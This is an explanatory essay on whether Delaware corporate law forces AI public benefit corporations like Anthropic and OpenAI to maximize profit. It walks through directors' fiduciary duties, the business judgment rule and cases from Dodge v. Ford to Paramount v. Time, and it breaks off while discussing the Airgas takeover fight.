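# Does corporate law force AI public benefit corporations to maximize profit?

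## What would it mean for the law to force a company to maximize profit?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding document and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created the form in 2013, and two leading AI developers have since adopted it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. It has not yet listed its shares. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are conventional for-profit corporations rather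 than PBCs. Until Anthropic's listing, all publicly traded PBCs were much smaller, such as the eyewear maker Warby Parker, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

Many people believe that the law requires every company to maximize profit for its shareholders. If that were true, an AI company that put revenue ahead of caution could excuse itself by saying that its directors had no lawful alternative. Judging that excuse requires some corporate law, starting with who owes legal duties to whom and what those duties are.

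### Who runs a corporation

Shareholders own the company's stock, elect its directors, and have a claim on whatever value remains after the company pays its contractual debts. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*) gives the job of running the business to the board of directors, not the shareholders, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board of a large company approves major plans and leaves daily management to officers such as the chief executive. *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) describes the board's most important work as choosing the chief executive and monitoring that person's performance.

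The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It has to contain very little, and can give the company's purpose as simply "any lawful act or activity." But under section 102(b)(1), in Delaware Code's *Formation*, it may also define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders in any way that does not contradict state law. It may also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's charter uses such a provision to let a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect four of the seven directors.

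Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, but American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to decide what its directors owe. That state is usually Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Disputes go to the Court of Chancery, a specialized court with seven judges and no juries. One judge decides each case and gives reasons in writing, and appeals go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court, as the State of Delaware's *Why Businesses Choose Delaware* explains.

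Judges matter more here than in most fields because the statute contains almost nothing about how directors must behave. Courts developed those duties case by case, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. Legislators can still overrule the courts, and lately they have done so quickly, so any statement of what Delaware law requires should include a date. Rock and Kahan (2026) recount in *The New Political Economy* that Delaware's legislature reversed three Court of Chancery decisions in 2024, within months of the rulings, and in 2025 reversed a decision the state's Supreme Court had made the year before.

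### What directors owe, and what courts check

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before making decisions and to look critically at what management tells them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the good of the corporation and to keep their own interests out of their decisions.

The question of profit falls under directors' duty of loyalty. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* says directors must consider which "legal, ethical course of action" will turn out best for shareholders, and makes clear that they may not have the company break the law to make money. In *In re Trados* (2013), the Court of Chancery described the duty as promoting the corporation's value for its shareholders' benefit, and by default that means value over the long term. "Maximize profit" is therefore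 an imprecise description of even a conventional corporation's duty. The court accepted that a company may give to charity or pay higher wages than it must, on the theory that this will bring in more profit later.

All of this describes a *standard of conduct*, which is how directors should act under the law. A *standard of review* is the test a court uses to decide whether directors are liable. The two standards are usually the same in other areas of life, but they differ for directors. Eisenberg's example of the usual case is a driver, who has a duty to drive carefully and is liable for failing to do so.

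Suppose the board of a conventional AI company cancels the launch of a lucrative model because the directors fear that people will misuse it, and a shareholder sues. Under the standard of conduct, the directors should have made the decision carefully and reasonably believed that it served the company and its shareholders. But if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, the judge will normally ask only whether the decision had some rational explanation, not whether it was reasonable. Fear of lawsuits or of losing customers' trust would probably be enough. The judge will not try to work out whether launching the model would have earned more.

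That leniency is the *business judgment rule*: courts presume that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly, and do not second-guess them. Eisenberg breaks the rule into four conditions:

- The directors made an actual decision. Simply failing to act does not count.
- They informed themselves to the extent they reasonably thought appropriate.
- They acted in good faith.
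- They had no financial interest in the matter.

Once these conditions hold, a decision loses in court only if it is irrational, and Eisenberg notes that people rarely call another person's conduct irrational, as opposed to unwise. He gives the example of a 1966 Pennsylvania case that managers lost. They had put company money into a plant they knew could not run at a profit, partly because it had no railroad siding, and they could not explain to the court why they had done so.

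One reason courts are so forgiving is that knowing how a decision turned out can bias judgments of it. Eisenberg cites an experiment in which 112 anesthesiologists reviewed case files describing identical patients and treatment. Some files described the resulting injury as temporary and others as permanent, and that difference alone shifted the reviewers' judgments of the care by 30 percent. A judge reviewing a failed business decision could make the same mistake.

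Eisenberg's other main reason is that shareholders want directors to take sensible risks. A board might have to choose between two $1 million investments. The risky one has a 75% chance of gaining $2 million and otherwise loses the stake, so its expected value is 0.75 × $2 million − 0.25 × $1 million = $1.25 million. The safe one has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise returns the stake, so its expected value is $900,000. Shareholders do better on average with the risky one, but directors who were personally liable for losses would be tempted to pick the safe one.

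William Allen, a former chief judge of the Court of Chancery, and two of its sitting judges argued that courts should drop even the rationality test when the other conditions hold. Eisenberg disagreed, saying that careful and honest people sometimes decide irrationally, and that an irrational decision is a sign that the process was worse than it looked.

The rule does not cover everything. The *Trados* court set out two stricter tests. Under *enhanced scrutiny*, directors who sell the company or fight off a hostile bidder must show that they acted reasonably. Under *entire fairness*, which applies when most of the board has a conflict of interest, they must prove that both the process and the price were fair. Carelessness can also cost directors their protection. When the board of Technicolor approved a sale of the company in the 1980s, most of the directors had barely heard of the deal before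 the meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the business judgment rule and made them prove that the price was fair. (They eventually did.)

Not everyone accepts Eisenberg's distinction between standards of conduct and standards of review. *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) calls the gap between them "ostensible" and says Eisenberg made an error, though it agrees that Delaware courts do more than ask whether directors had a duty and breached it. The *Trados* court adopted the distinction and said that the standard of review is the more forgiving of the two in every situation, so a Delaware judge will probably apply it.

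### Three things "the law forces us" can mean

**A duty exists on paper.** Here the speaker means that the legal standard of conduct calls for directors to pursue profit, whether or not anyone would sue. Such a duty still matters because conscientious directors want to follow the law, and their lawyers will advise them to.

**Someone can sue and win.** This is much harder to establish. When a board's decision harms the company, the legal claim normally belongs to the company, so a shareholder has to bring a *derivative suit*, which asserts the claim on the corporation's behalf (Palm and Kearney, *The Basics of Directors' Duties in Delaware*, 1997). Because the board controls the company's claims, the shareholder must either ask the directors to sue or give specific reasons why asking would be pointless.

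*Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) illustrates how specific a shareholder's complaint must be. A parking company had promised $150,000 a year, plus a share of profits, to a 75-year-old who owned 47% of its stock, and it had to pay even if he became unable to work. The shareholder who sued alleged that this man had picked every director. The Delaware Supreme Court found the complaint too vague to proceed but let the shareholder amend it. The court revised the test in 2021 but still requires specific allegations. A complaint that disinterested directors were too cautious about safety would start from a weaker position than the one in *Aronson*.

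A shareholder who wins might not collect any money, either. Section 102(b)(7) lets a corporation's charter include an *exculpation* clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder seeking damages from protected directors has to prove something worse than carelessness. A court could still order the board to stop or undo what it did.

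**Shareholders can punish the board.** They can vote directors out, generally without giving a reason, and investors can refuse to supply more money. This pressure can be severe, but it is not a legal duty. Delaware judges, including one quoted in *Trados*, have said repeatedly that directors need not do what most shareholders want.

Anthropic's directors may well feel that they have to keep revenue growing, but if so, the cause is the company's spending plans and has little to do with fiduciary duty. Public shareholders cannot outvote the seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, or the trust that elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this arrangement as insulation from investor pressure, though it protects the company only from shareholder votes and not from financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has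 committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year, and that it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

### The claim in four premises

Investor pressure is therefore not enough for someone who says that corporate law left an AI company no choice but to put profit first. That claim needs all of the following to be true:

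1. The directors had to put shareholders' financial interests first.
2. The safer or more mission-driven choice would have breached that duty.
3. Someone could have enforced the duty in court.
4. The company could not have adopted different rules.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, then a conventional corporation, is about the strongest case for the claim. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that Twitter's directors would have had to sell even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. The offer was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth that, in his view, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. The first two premises look strong here, because the offer could be compared with a valuation and the business judgment rule gives directors less protection when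 they are selling a company. The third looks plausible too, since shareholders who had missed out on a large premium would have had a strong reason to sue.

Most AI company decisions that worry people are not like that. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns (CNA, 2026). Nobody had put a price on the alternative. Had a conventional corporation done the same, the second premise would have been hard to establish under the business judgment rule. For OpenAI, even the first premise fails, because its charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

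The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, and it is weak even for Twitter. Gadinis himself described the forced sale as the situation that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid. Founders can adopt such a charter when they start a company, and a public company can convert later. The software company Veeva Systems listed as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. Etsy, the online marketplace, decided against converting and in 2017 cited legal uncertainty about the new form as one reason.

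## What have courts said conventional corporations owe their shareholders?

The claim that a conventional corporation's directors must put shareholders' financial interests first rests mostly on a few court opinions. People usually quote a sentence or two from each. Those sentences are much stronger than the courts' orders, so it helps to know what the shareholder in each case wanted, what the judges ordered and what they left unchanged.

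### Ford's dividends

The oldest of these cases is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). According to the opinion, the Ford Motor Company earned about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and ended that year with nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford owned 58% of the stock. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who were among the first investors and by then had their own car company, owned 10%.

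Between 1911 and 1915 the company paid $41 million in special dividends, on top of a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. Ford then decided to stop the special dividends and use the money to roughly double the main factory and build an iron smelter on the River Rouge, near Detroit. The company also cut the price of its car from $440 to $360, although it could have sold every car it made at the old price. The judges estimated that the price cut would cost the company at least $48 million in a year.

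The Dodges asked the court to stop the expansion and make the company pay out at least three-quarters of its cash surplus. Ford gave a decent commercial answer in his written defense: the company had cut prices almost every year, sold more cars each time and prospered. Roe (2021) adds that Ford Motor had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for River Rouge. But Ford had also told the press that he wanted to employ more people and help them "build up their lives and their homes." His testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. Linda Kawaguchi, in the *Chapman Law Review*, quotes another scholar who called this "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant in any trial."

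The judges replied that a company like Ford Motor exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders," and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end itself. They ordered Ford Motor to pay a dividend of $19,275,385.96.

The Michigan Supreme Court did, however, let the expansion go ahead. It reversed the trial court's orders banning the smelter and capping the company's total assets, remarking that "judges are not business experts." It also left the price cut alone, and counted prices, wages and working hours among the matters that directors decide. The judges calculated that the company could afford both the building program and the dividend, since the program would cost about $24 million and leave nearly $30 million from which to pay the dividend.

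*Dodge* therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a controlling shareholder cannot keep a huge cash surplus in the company and tell the minority that they have already had enough. Michigan courts already had a rule that they would order a dividend if directors refused one in bad faith and the company could easily pay it. Rhee (2023) says that the court "gratuitously remarked" on what corporations are for, meaning that it didn't need the famous sentence to decide the case. That seems slightly unfair, because the judges were answering Ford's lawyers, who had argued that humanitarian motives gave a court no reason to interfere. But the judges let the expansion and the price cut stand in spite of those motives, which they would hardly have done if they had meant to enforce profit maximization across the business.

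Scholars still disagree about how much weight to give the case. Bainbridge (2023), in *The Battle of River Rouge*, calls it the seminal case on directors' duties and profit maximization, while Financial History (2022) says it did not make profit maximization the directors' guide. The decision does not bind courts in other states, as ProMarket points out. Ford bought the Dodges' stake later in 1919 for $25 million.

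### Selling the company

Delaware's most demanding rule applies to a company that is up for sale, and is named after a takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Laster (2024), the judge in a later case about Meta, recounted that fight at length in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg*.

Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the investor Ron Perelman, offered $47.50 a share for Revlon. Revlon's board thought this was too low. It adopted a rights plan, which makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, and swapped 10 million of its shares for notes, a form of company debt. The Delaware Supreme Court later upheld both steps. Pantry Pride then raised its bid to $53 and then to $56.25. Revlon's board agreed instead to sell to Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, for $57.25 a share. It also gave Forstmann several advantages meant to keep Pantry Pride out, including an option to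 buy some of Revlon's best assets and a promise not to look for other buyers. In return, Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes, which had fallen.

That promise led the Delaware Supreme Court to rule against the board in *Revlon* (1986). The court held that once the directors had decided to sell the company for cash, they had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders." Instead, they had used part of their bargaining power to help the noteholders, whose rights were already fixed by contract. While a company stays in business, looking after lenders can benefit shareholders, because the company may want to borrow again. Shareholders who are about to be cashed out don't get that benefit.

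The court refused to let Forstmann enforce the special protections, so Pantry Pride could compete for Revlon. It did not say the board should have put the company up for sale in the first place.

Later Delaware decisions settled that the *Revlon* duty applies when a board starts an auction or a break-up of the company, or agrees to a deal that hands control to a particular buyer. The duty usually does not apply to a merger paid for in shares if control of the combined company stays spread among public investors. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Lyondell Chemical v. Ryan* (2009) that an unwanted bid does not trigger the duty by itself. *Revlon* is therefore narrower than Gadinis's account of the Twitter sale might suggest, because it governs how a board sells control. A board that would rather stay independent has to justify its defenses under enhanced scrutiny, but *Revlon* does not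 require it to hold an auction.

The rule could still constrain the directors of a conventional AI company. If they decided to sell the company for cash, they could not accept a lower bid from a buyer they thought would handle its models more carefully.

The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) reports that 32 other states responded to *Revlon* with "constituency statutes." The weaker ones let directors consider employees, customers and others while still serving shareholders, and the strongest let directors decide whose interests come first. In *Revlon*, the judges said that outside an auction, a board may consider other groups so long as there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders." The Grunin Center therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as an approach "that focused only on profit maximization."

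### eBay and craigslist

Ford and Revlon clearly wanted to make money, but craigslist's owners openly did not want to make more of it. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010) is the closest Delaware has come to testing such a company. Chandler decided the case as head of the Court of Chancery, after a nine-day trial.

craigslist was then the most-used classified advertising site in the United States, with about 34 employees in an old Victorian house in San Francisco. Nearly all its listings were free. It charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and it sold no advertising space. Those fees apparently more than covered its needs. Craig Newmark, who founded it, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, ran it largely as a community service.

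eBay got in because of an earlier quarrel about the same thing. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, had demanded that the company charge for more of its listings, and when the other two resisted he put his shares on the market. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million to acquire them. Knowlton received $16 million of this, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each, a fact that Chandler would later hold against them. Newmark now owned 42.6% of craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%.

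The shareholders' agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, at a price. If it did so, it would lose its veto over various company decisions, although its shares would also become free of restrictions on whom it could sell them to. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake. Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, answered that eBay would be glad to buy the rest of craigslist instead. Newmark and Buckmaster spent six months with their lawyers, and on 1 January 2008 they approved three measures without warning eBay:

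- A rights plan. If eBay bought even another 0.01% of the company, or if an outsider acquired 15%, the plan would let shareholders buy new stock at $0.00005 a share. The threat of that dilution meant that eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer.
- A staggered board. Shareholders would elect one of the three directors each year, instead of all three at once.
- A share offer. craigslist would issue one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave it a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match any outside offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted. eBay declined, and its stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9%.

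The drop to 24.9% left eBay unable to elect a director by itself. Craigslist used *cumulative voting*, which gives each share as many votes as there are open seats and lets a shareholder put all of them on one candidate. With three seats open and 100 shares in total, eBay's 28.4% gave it 28.4 × 3 = 85.2 votes for a single candidate. Newmark and Buckmaster had 71.6 × 3 = 214.8 votes, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, so they could not stop eBay from winning a seat. At 24.9%, eBay had 74.7 votes, and the other two could give 75.1 to each of their three candidates. Evidence at trial suggested that they had picked the five-to-one ratio for this reason. The staggered board had the same effect, since concentrating votes doesn't help when only one seat is open.

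Chandler tested each measure under a different standard of review. He upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule because keeping a competitor out of confidential board discussions was a rational business purpose. Delaware law does not entitle a minority shareholder to a board seat, and eBay had given up its veto over charter changes by choosing to compete.

Chandler reviewed the share offer under entire fairness, the strictest test, because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and then profited from it as shareholders. The offer failed because its seemingly equal terms benefited the two men. Their shares already carried a right of first refusal in each other's favor, so they gave up little, while eBay would have had to encumber shares it could sell freely. This was an ordinary self-dealing ruling that Chandler could have made about any company, however strongly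 it pursued profit.

Only the ruling on the rights plan depended on craigslist's purpose. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny, which required Newmark and Buckmaster to show that the company faced a genuine threat and that the plan was a reasonable response to it. They said that after they died their heirs might sell to eBay, which would abandon the public-service mission and charge for far more of the site's services. They relied on an earlier case in which the Delaware courts had let the directors of Time Inc. defend the company's journalistic culture against a takeover.

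Chandler did not believe the explanation, and found that Newmark and Buckmaster had adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing. He also thought the plan would not serve its stated purpose, because as majority owners they could keep craigslist as it was whether or not eBay sold its shares. And he held that the law did not allow that purpose, because a board may not use a rights plan to defend a policy that "admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the company for its shareholders. He wrote that the "Inc." in the company's name had to mean something, and that the two men had chosen that corporate form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

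The two men hurt their case with what they had said about their purpose. They convinced Chandler that they sincerely believed craigslist should not be in the business of making its shareholders as rich as possible, and he said he admired them for it. A better defense would have been that the mission increased profits. Buckmaster testified that craigslist owed its commercial success to the mission and would have been an also-ran without it. Chandler himself suspected that free listings attracted the people employers and New York brokers paid to reach. But he called this a sales tactic, and said the defendants had made no serious attempt to prove that refusing to charge for more of the listings brought shareholders a higher profit.

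This suggests that directors of a cautious AI company would give up their best argument if they testified that they did not care whether caution was ever profitable.

Chandler cancelled the rights plan and the share offer but left the staggered board in place. He awarded no damages, and he refused to make Newmark and Buckmaster pay eBay's legal bills because they had honestly believed that all three measures were lawful. He did not order craigslist to charge for more listings, sell advertising or pay a dividend. eBay had sued over the three measures and had not asked for any of that. Chandler observed that the two men were "perfectly able" to keep the company's culture going for as long as they held a majority. After the ruling, craigslist could carry on as before, except that eBay was free to sell its whole stake to a single buyer.

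If eBay had sued over the free listings themselves, the outcome would have been uncertain. The business judgment rule would normally have applied, and Newmark and Buckmaster would probably have won if they had claimed that free listings ultimately helped shareholders. Given their testimony, they might not have been willing to claim that.

In its 2010 commentary *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark*, the Delaware law firm Morris James advised people who want to run their company as a hobby to be choosy about whose money they take. That is sensible advice, but the case did not stop craigslist's controlling shareholders from running it that way.

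### Which shareholders, and which of their interests?

All three cases treat "the shareholders" as a group with a common interest. But *In re Trados* (2013), the Court of Chancery decision that supplied much of the vocabulary for directors' duties, involved a company whose shareholders wanted different things.

Venture capital funds had financed Trados, a translation software company, by buying preferred stock. In 2005 the board agreed to sell the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The remaining $52.2 million went to the preferred shareholders, whose contract entitled them to $57.9 million before the common shareholders received anything. The common shareholders received nothing, and one of them sued.

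Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, who later decided the Meta case, held that directors should try to increase the company's value for its *residual claimants*, who are entitled to whatever is left after everyone else is paid. In practice, these are the common shareholders. Lenders, employees and suppliers can protect themselves by contract, and so can preferred shareholders to the extent of their special rights. Common shareholders have no fixed sum to claim, so they rely mostly on the directors' loyalty for protection. Their capital also stays in the company indefinitely, which is why the directors' duty is to increase value over the long term.

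This is about as clear a statement of shareholder primacy as Delaware has produced, but the shareholder who brought the case lost and received no damages. Most of the directors had conflicts of interest and had barely thought about the common stock, so Laster made them prove that the sale was entirely fair. They succeeded because he found that the common stock had no realistic chance of ever being worth anything, which made zero a fair price.

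*Trados* settled which shareholders directors should have in mind. A lawsuit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and well-known shareholder advocate, raised the more unusual question of whether directors should also consider what else those shareholders own. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look after the market as a whole, supported the lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

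The argument was that sensible investors diversify, so most of Meta's public shareholders also own shares in nearly every other large company, and their wealth depends far more on the whole economy than on Meta. If Meta makes an extra dollar by doing several dollars' worth of damage elsewhere in the economy, those shareholders end up poorer. Economists call such damage a *negative externality*, and the standard example is a factory that saves money by polluting. On this argument, directors who owe loyalty to their shareholders should avoid causing such damage, even when it is profitable for Meta.

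McRitchie's complaint drew on leaked internal documents. Press reports based on them said that Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm in ways that raised engagement while spreading misinformation and violent content. The complaint also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board said the company had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. McRitchie said that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock, and that they should have to prove their decisions were entirely fair.

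Meta's directors did not deny that they ran the company to increase its own value, and said that Delaware law required them to. Large technology companies rarely offer a defense so close to "the law forces us" in court.

Laster dismissed the case before trial. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company, a point he thought so basic that no Delaware court had ever needed to state it. He relied partly on *Revlon*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court had not let directors consider what the company's noteholders stood to gain from their notes. Many of those noteholders were probably still shareholders, since the company had issued the notes in exchange for their shares. If directors may not consider a shareholder's notes in the same company, they can hardly have a duty to consider that person's shares in other companies. Laster also foresaw that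 such a duty would require judges to decide whether business decisions had harmed the whole economy.

Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta, summarized the ruling in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) as a duty "to maximize the long-term value of the corporation." That fairly describes the standard of conduct, and Laster himself used the word "maximize" when discussing *Revlon*. But he decided only that Meta's directors had no duty to protect the rest of the economy at Meta's expense, not that they had to tolerate the harms alleged in the complaint. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the outcome unsurprising but criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on what boards may do voluntarily. The better reading is that boards keep their usual freedom. Meta's directors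 could spend more on protecting teenagers if they thought that angry parents, regulators or lawsuits would otherwise cost the company more in the long run.

Laster also explained how a company could adopt McRitchie's theory. It can write different duties into its charter, and the Delaware Court of Chancery opinion lists three parts of the corporation statute that might allow this. They cover charter clauses that limit the company's purpose, limit the powers of the company or its directors, or tailor directors' duties directly. So even a conventional corporation may have some choice about its directors' duties.

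The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship sees a drawback to that flexibility. Critics of the PBC had long worried that its existence would make courts stricter with other companies, since a judge can now tell a conventional company that it should have picked a different form if it wanted different duties. The Grunin Center thinks Laster's remarks support that worry.

### How much of this is law?

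Scholars and judges have argued for decades about whether these cases establish a legal duty to put shareholders first. Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, argued in "The Dangers of Denial" (2015) that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must treat shareholders' welfare as the only end, and may help workers or the public only as a means to it. He was not enthusiastic about the results, but he complained that people who want kinder companies pretend the rule does not exist instead of trying to change it.

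In *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, Yosifon similarly calls shareholder primacy "black letter corporate law," but stresses that the board has complete discretion over how to pursue that goal.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, thought the duty was largely a myth. In "Why We Should Stop Teaching *Dodge v. Ford*" (2008), Stout argued that the case's famous sentence was unnecessary to the decision, that the dispute was really about a majority owner mistreating minority shareholders, and that Delaware's courts hardly ever cited the case. On this view, *Revlon* is an exception for companies being sold. Otherwise, the business judgment rule lets directors do more or less as they like, and Stout saw little point in calling something a duty if courts do not enforce it.

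Einer Elhauge of Harvard went further in "Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest" (2005). Almost any generous decision can be described as good for business eventually, so courts cannot let directors manage a company without also letting them give up some profit. Elhauge argued that the law also deliberately gives directors some room, within limits, to behave decently at shareholders' expense, because shareholders who only watch the share price feel none of the social pressure that restrains other owners.

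Strine and Stout can both be right, because much of their disagreement comes from describing different standards. Strine was mostly describing the standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to aim at, while Stout was mostly describing the standard of review, under which directors who aim at something else usually face no consequences.

Only Elhauge's claim, that directors may knowingly sacrifice profit, really conflicts with Strine's, and the Delaware opinions favor Strine on that point. Under *Revlon*, directors may consider other people's interests only where shareholders benefit too. *eBay*, decided after Elhauge and Stout published their articles, is worse for them because Chandler struck down a board's decision partly for having the wrong purpose. But the case concerned a takeover defense, and Chandler had other grounds for his ruling.

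So the cases give good support to the premise that directors of a *conventional* Delaware corporation are supposed to aim at long-term value for shareholders, which is the first premise of the claim that an AI company had no choice. They give much less support to the idea that somebody could have enforced this against a cautious product decision. The shareholders who won complained about hoarded cash, a skewed auction, and defensive measures aimed at one investor. None of them got a court to make a company raise its prices or sell something it preferred not to sell.

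Defenders of corporate freedom also cite *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), a US Supreme Court case in which a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. One argument against the company was that a for-profit corporation exists to make money and so cannot practice a religion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, answered that modern corporate law does not require for-profit corporations to "pursue profit at the expense of everything else," and that many of them do not.

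The remark is accurate, since even Strine would let a company give to charity, but it is weak evidence about directors' duties in Delaware. The court was interpreting a federal statute on religious freedom, whereas directors' duties come from state law, and Hobby Lobby is an Oklahoma company. More importantly, a single family owned all of the company and agreed about how to run it. Chandler had made the same point about craigslist four years earlier, when he said there would have been no one to object if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected.

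## How much freedom does a conventional board have in practice?

The shareholders who won those cases wanted a dividend, a fair auction or the freedom to sell their stake. William Shlensky lost when he asked a court to make a company pursue what looked like an easy profit.

### Night baseball

According to H2O's online casebook *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a Chicago Cubs shareholder named Shlensky sued the team's directors for refusing to install lights at its ballpark, Wrigley Field. The Cubs were a Delaware corporation that Philip Wrigley, one of the directors, controlled. By the mid-1960s, the other 19 major league baseball teams all scheduled night games, when more people could come, and the Cubs were losing money on baseball.

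In Shlensky v. Wrigley, a minority shareholder sued the directors of the Chicago Cubs for refusing to install lights for night games. According to the complaint, Wrigley, the club's president, thought baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the neighborhood, and had admitted he did not care whether lights would make the club money. An Illinois appeals court took all this as true, as courts do at that stage, and still upheld the dismissal of the case in 1968. The judges offered commercial reasons of their own for the decision, that fans might stay away from a ballpark in a declining area and that the club had an interest in the value of its property. They added that they were not calling the decision correct, which was beyond their ability to judge, and noted that Shlensky had not shown that night games would bring in more than they cost. According to H2O's summary,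 the court will not second-guess a board unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

Shlensky v. Wrigley, the Illinois case about the Cubs' refusal to install lights, does not bind Delaware's courts, but they apply a similar test. They ask whether a board's decision could have had any rational business purpose, so a judge can think of a purpose that the directors never mentioned.

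### Waste and exculpation

A shareholder can still challenge a decision as *waste*, which means an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company got enough in return. Plaintiffs very rarely prove it. Disney's shareholders failed in 2006, although the company paid its former president Michael Ovitz about $130 million in severance after 14 months in the job. Waste is even harder to prove when a board only passes up revenue, because the company has not handed its assets to anyone.

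Exculpation protects directors' own money. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. The ruling alarmed boards and their insurers, and the legislature responded the next year by allowing exculpation clauses. Most large companies then adopted them. If the charter has such a clause, a judge can dismiss a claim for damages early unless the complaint gives good grounds for suspecting disloyalty or bad faith.

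That leaves bad faith as the main danger for directors who have no financial conflict. In the Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors act in bad faith when, for example, they intentionally act for some purpose other than the company's best interests. Directors who say openly that they are not trying to benefit the company or its shareholders could therefore lose the protection of both the business judgment rule and the exculpation clause.

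### Turning down a premium

Takeover bids test a board's freedom harder, because the bidder puts a price on what shareholders give up if the board refuses. Time Inc., the magazine publisher, had planned for years to expand into entertainment when it agreed in March 1989 to merge with Warner Communications. On 7 June, about two weeks before Time's shareholders were due to vote, Paramount offered $175 in cash for each Time share, which had been trading at $126. Paramount later raised its bid to $200, a premium of 59%. Time's directors rejected both bids and turned the merger into a purchase of Warner, which did not need a shareholder vote but required Time to take on $7 billion to $10 billion of debt.

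In *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let Time's directors reject Paramount's cash offer and pursue their planned deal with Warner. Paramount argued that a cash offer for every share could threaten shareholders only by being too low. The court rejected this argument because it would require judges to decide whether the bid or the Warner deal was better. It also accepted that shareholders might take Paramount's cash without understanding what the Warner deal could bring them. It held that directors have no general duty to maximize shareholder value in the short term, even during a takeover fight.

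The Time ruling gives directors a lot of freedom over timing but less over the company's aims. The court described their power as setting a course "designed to enhance corporate profitability," and Time's board had argued throughout that Warner offered shareholders more in the long run.

Time's directors had another deal to offer, but Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, had only its own business plan when its competitor Air Products made a public bid of $60 a share in February 2010. By December the bid had reached $70, which Air Products called its best and final offer. Airgas's board said the company was worth at least $78 and used a rights plan to block the bid. Air Products had meanwhile persuaded shareholders to elect three of its nominees to the board. The three asked for another outside financial adviser, studied the figures and sided with the other directors.

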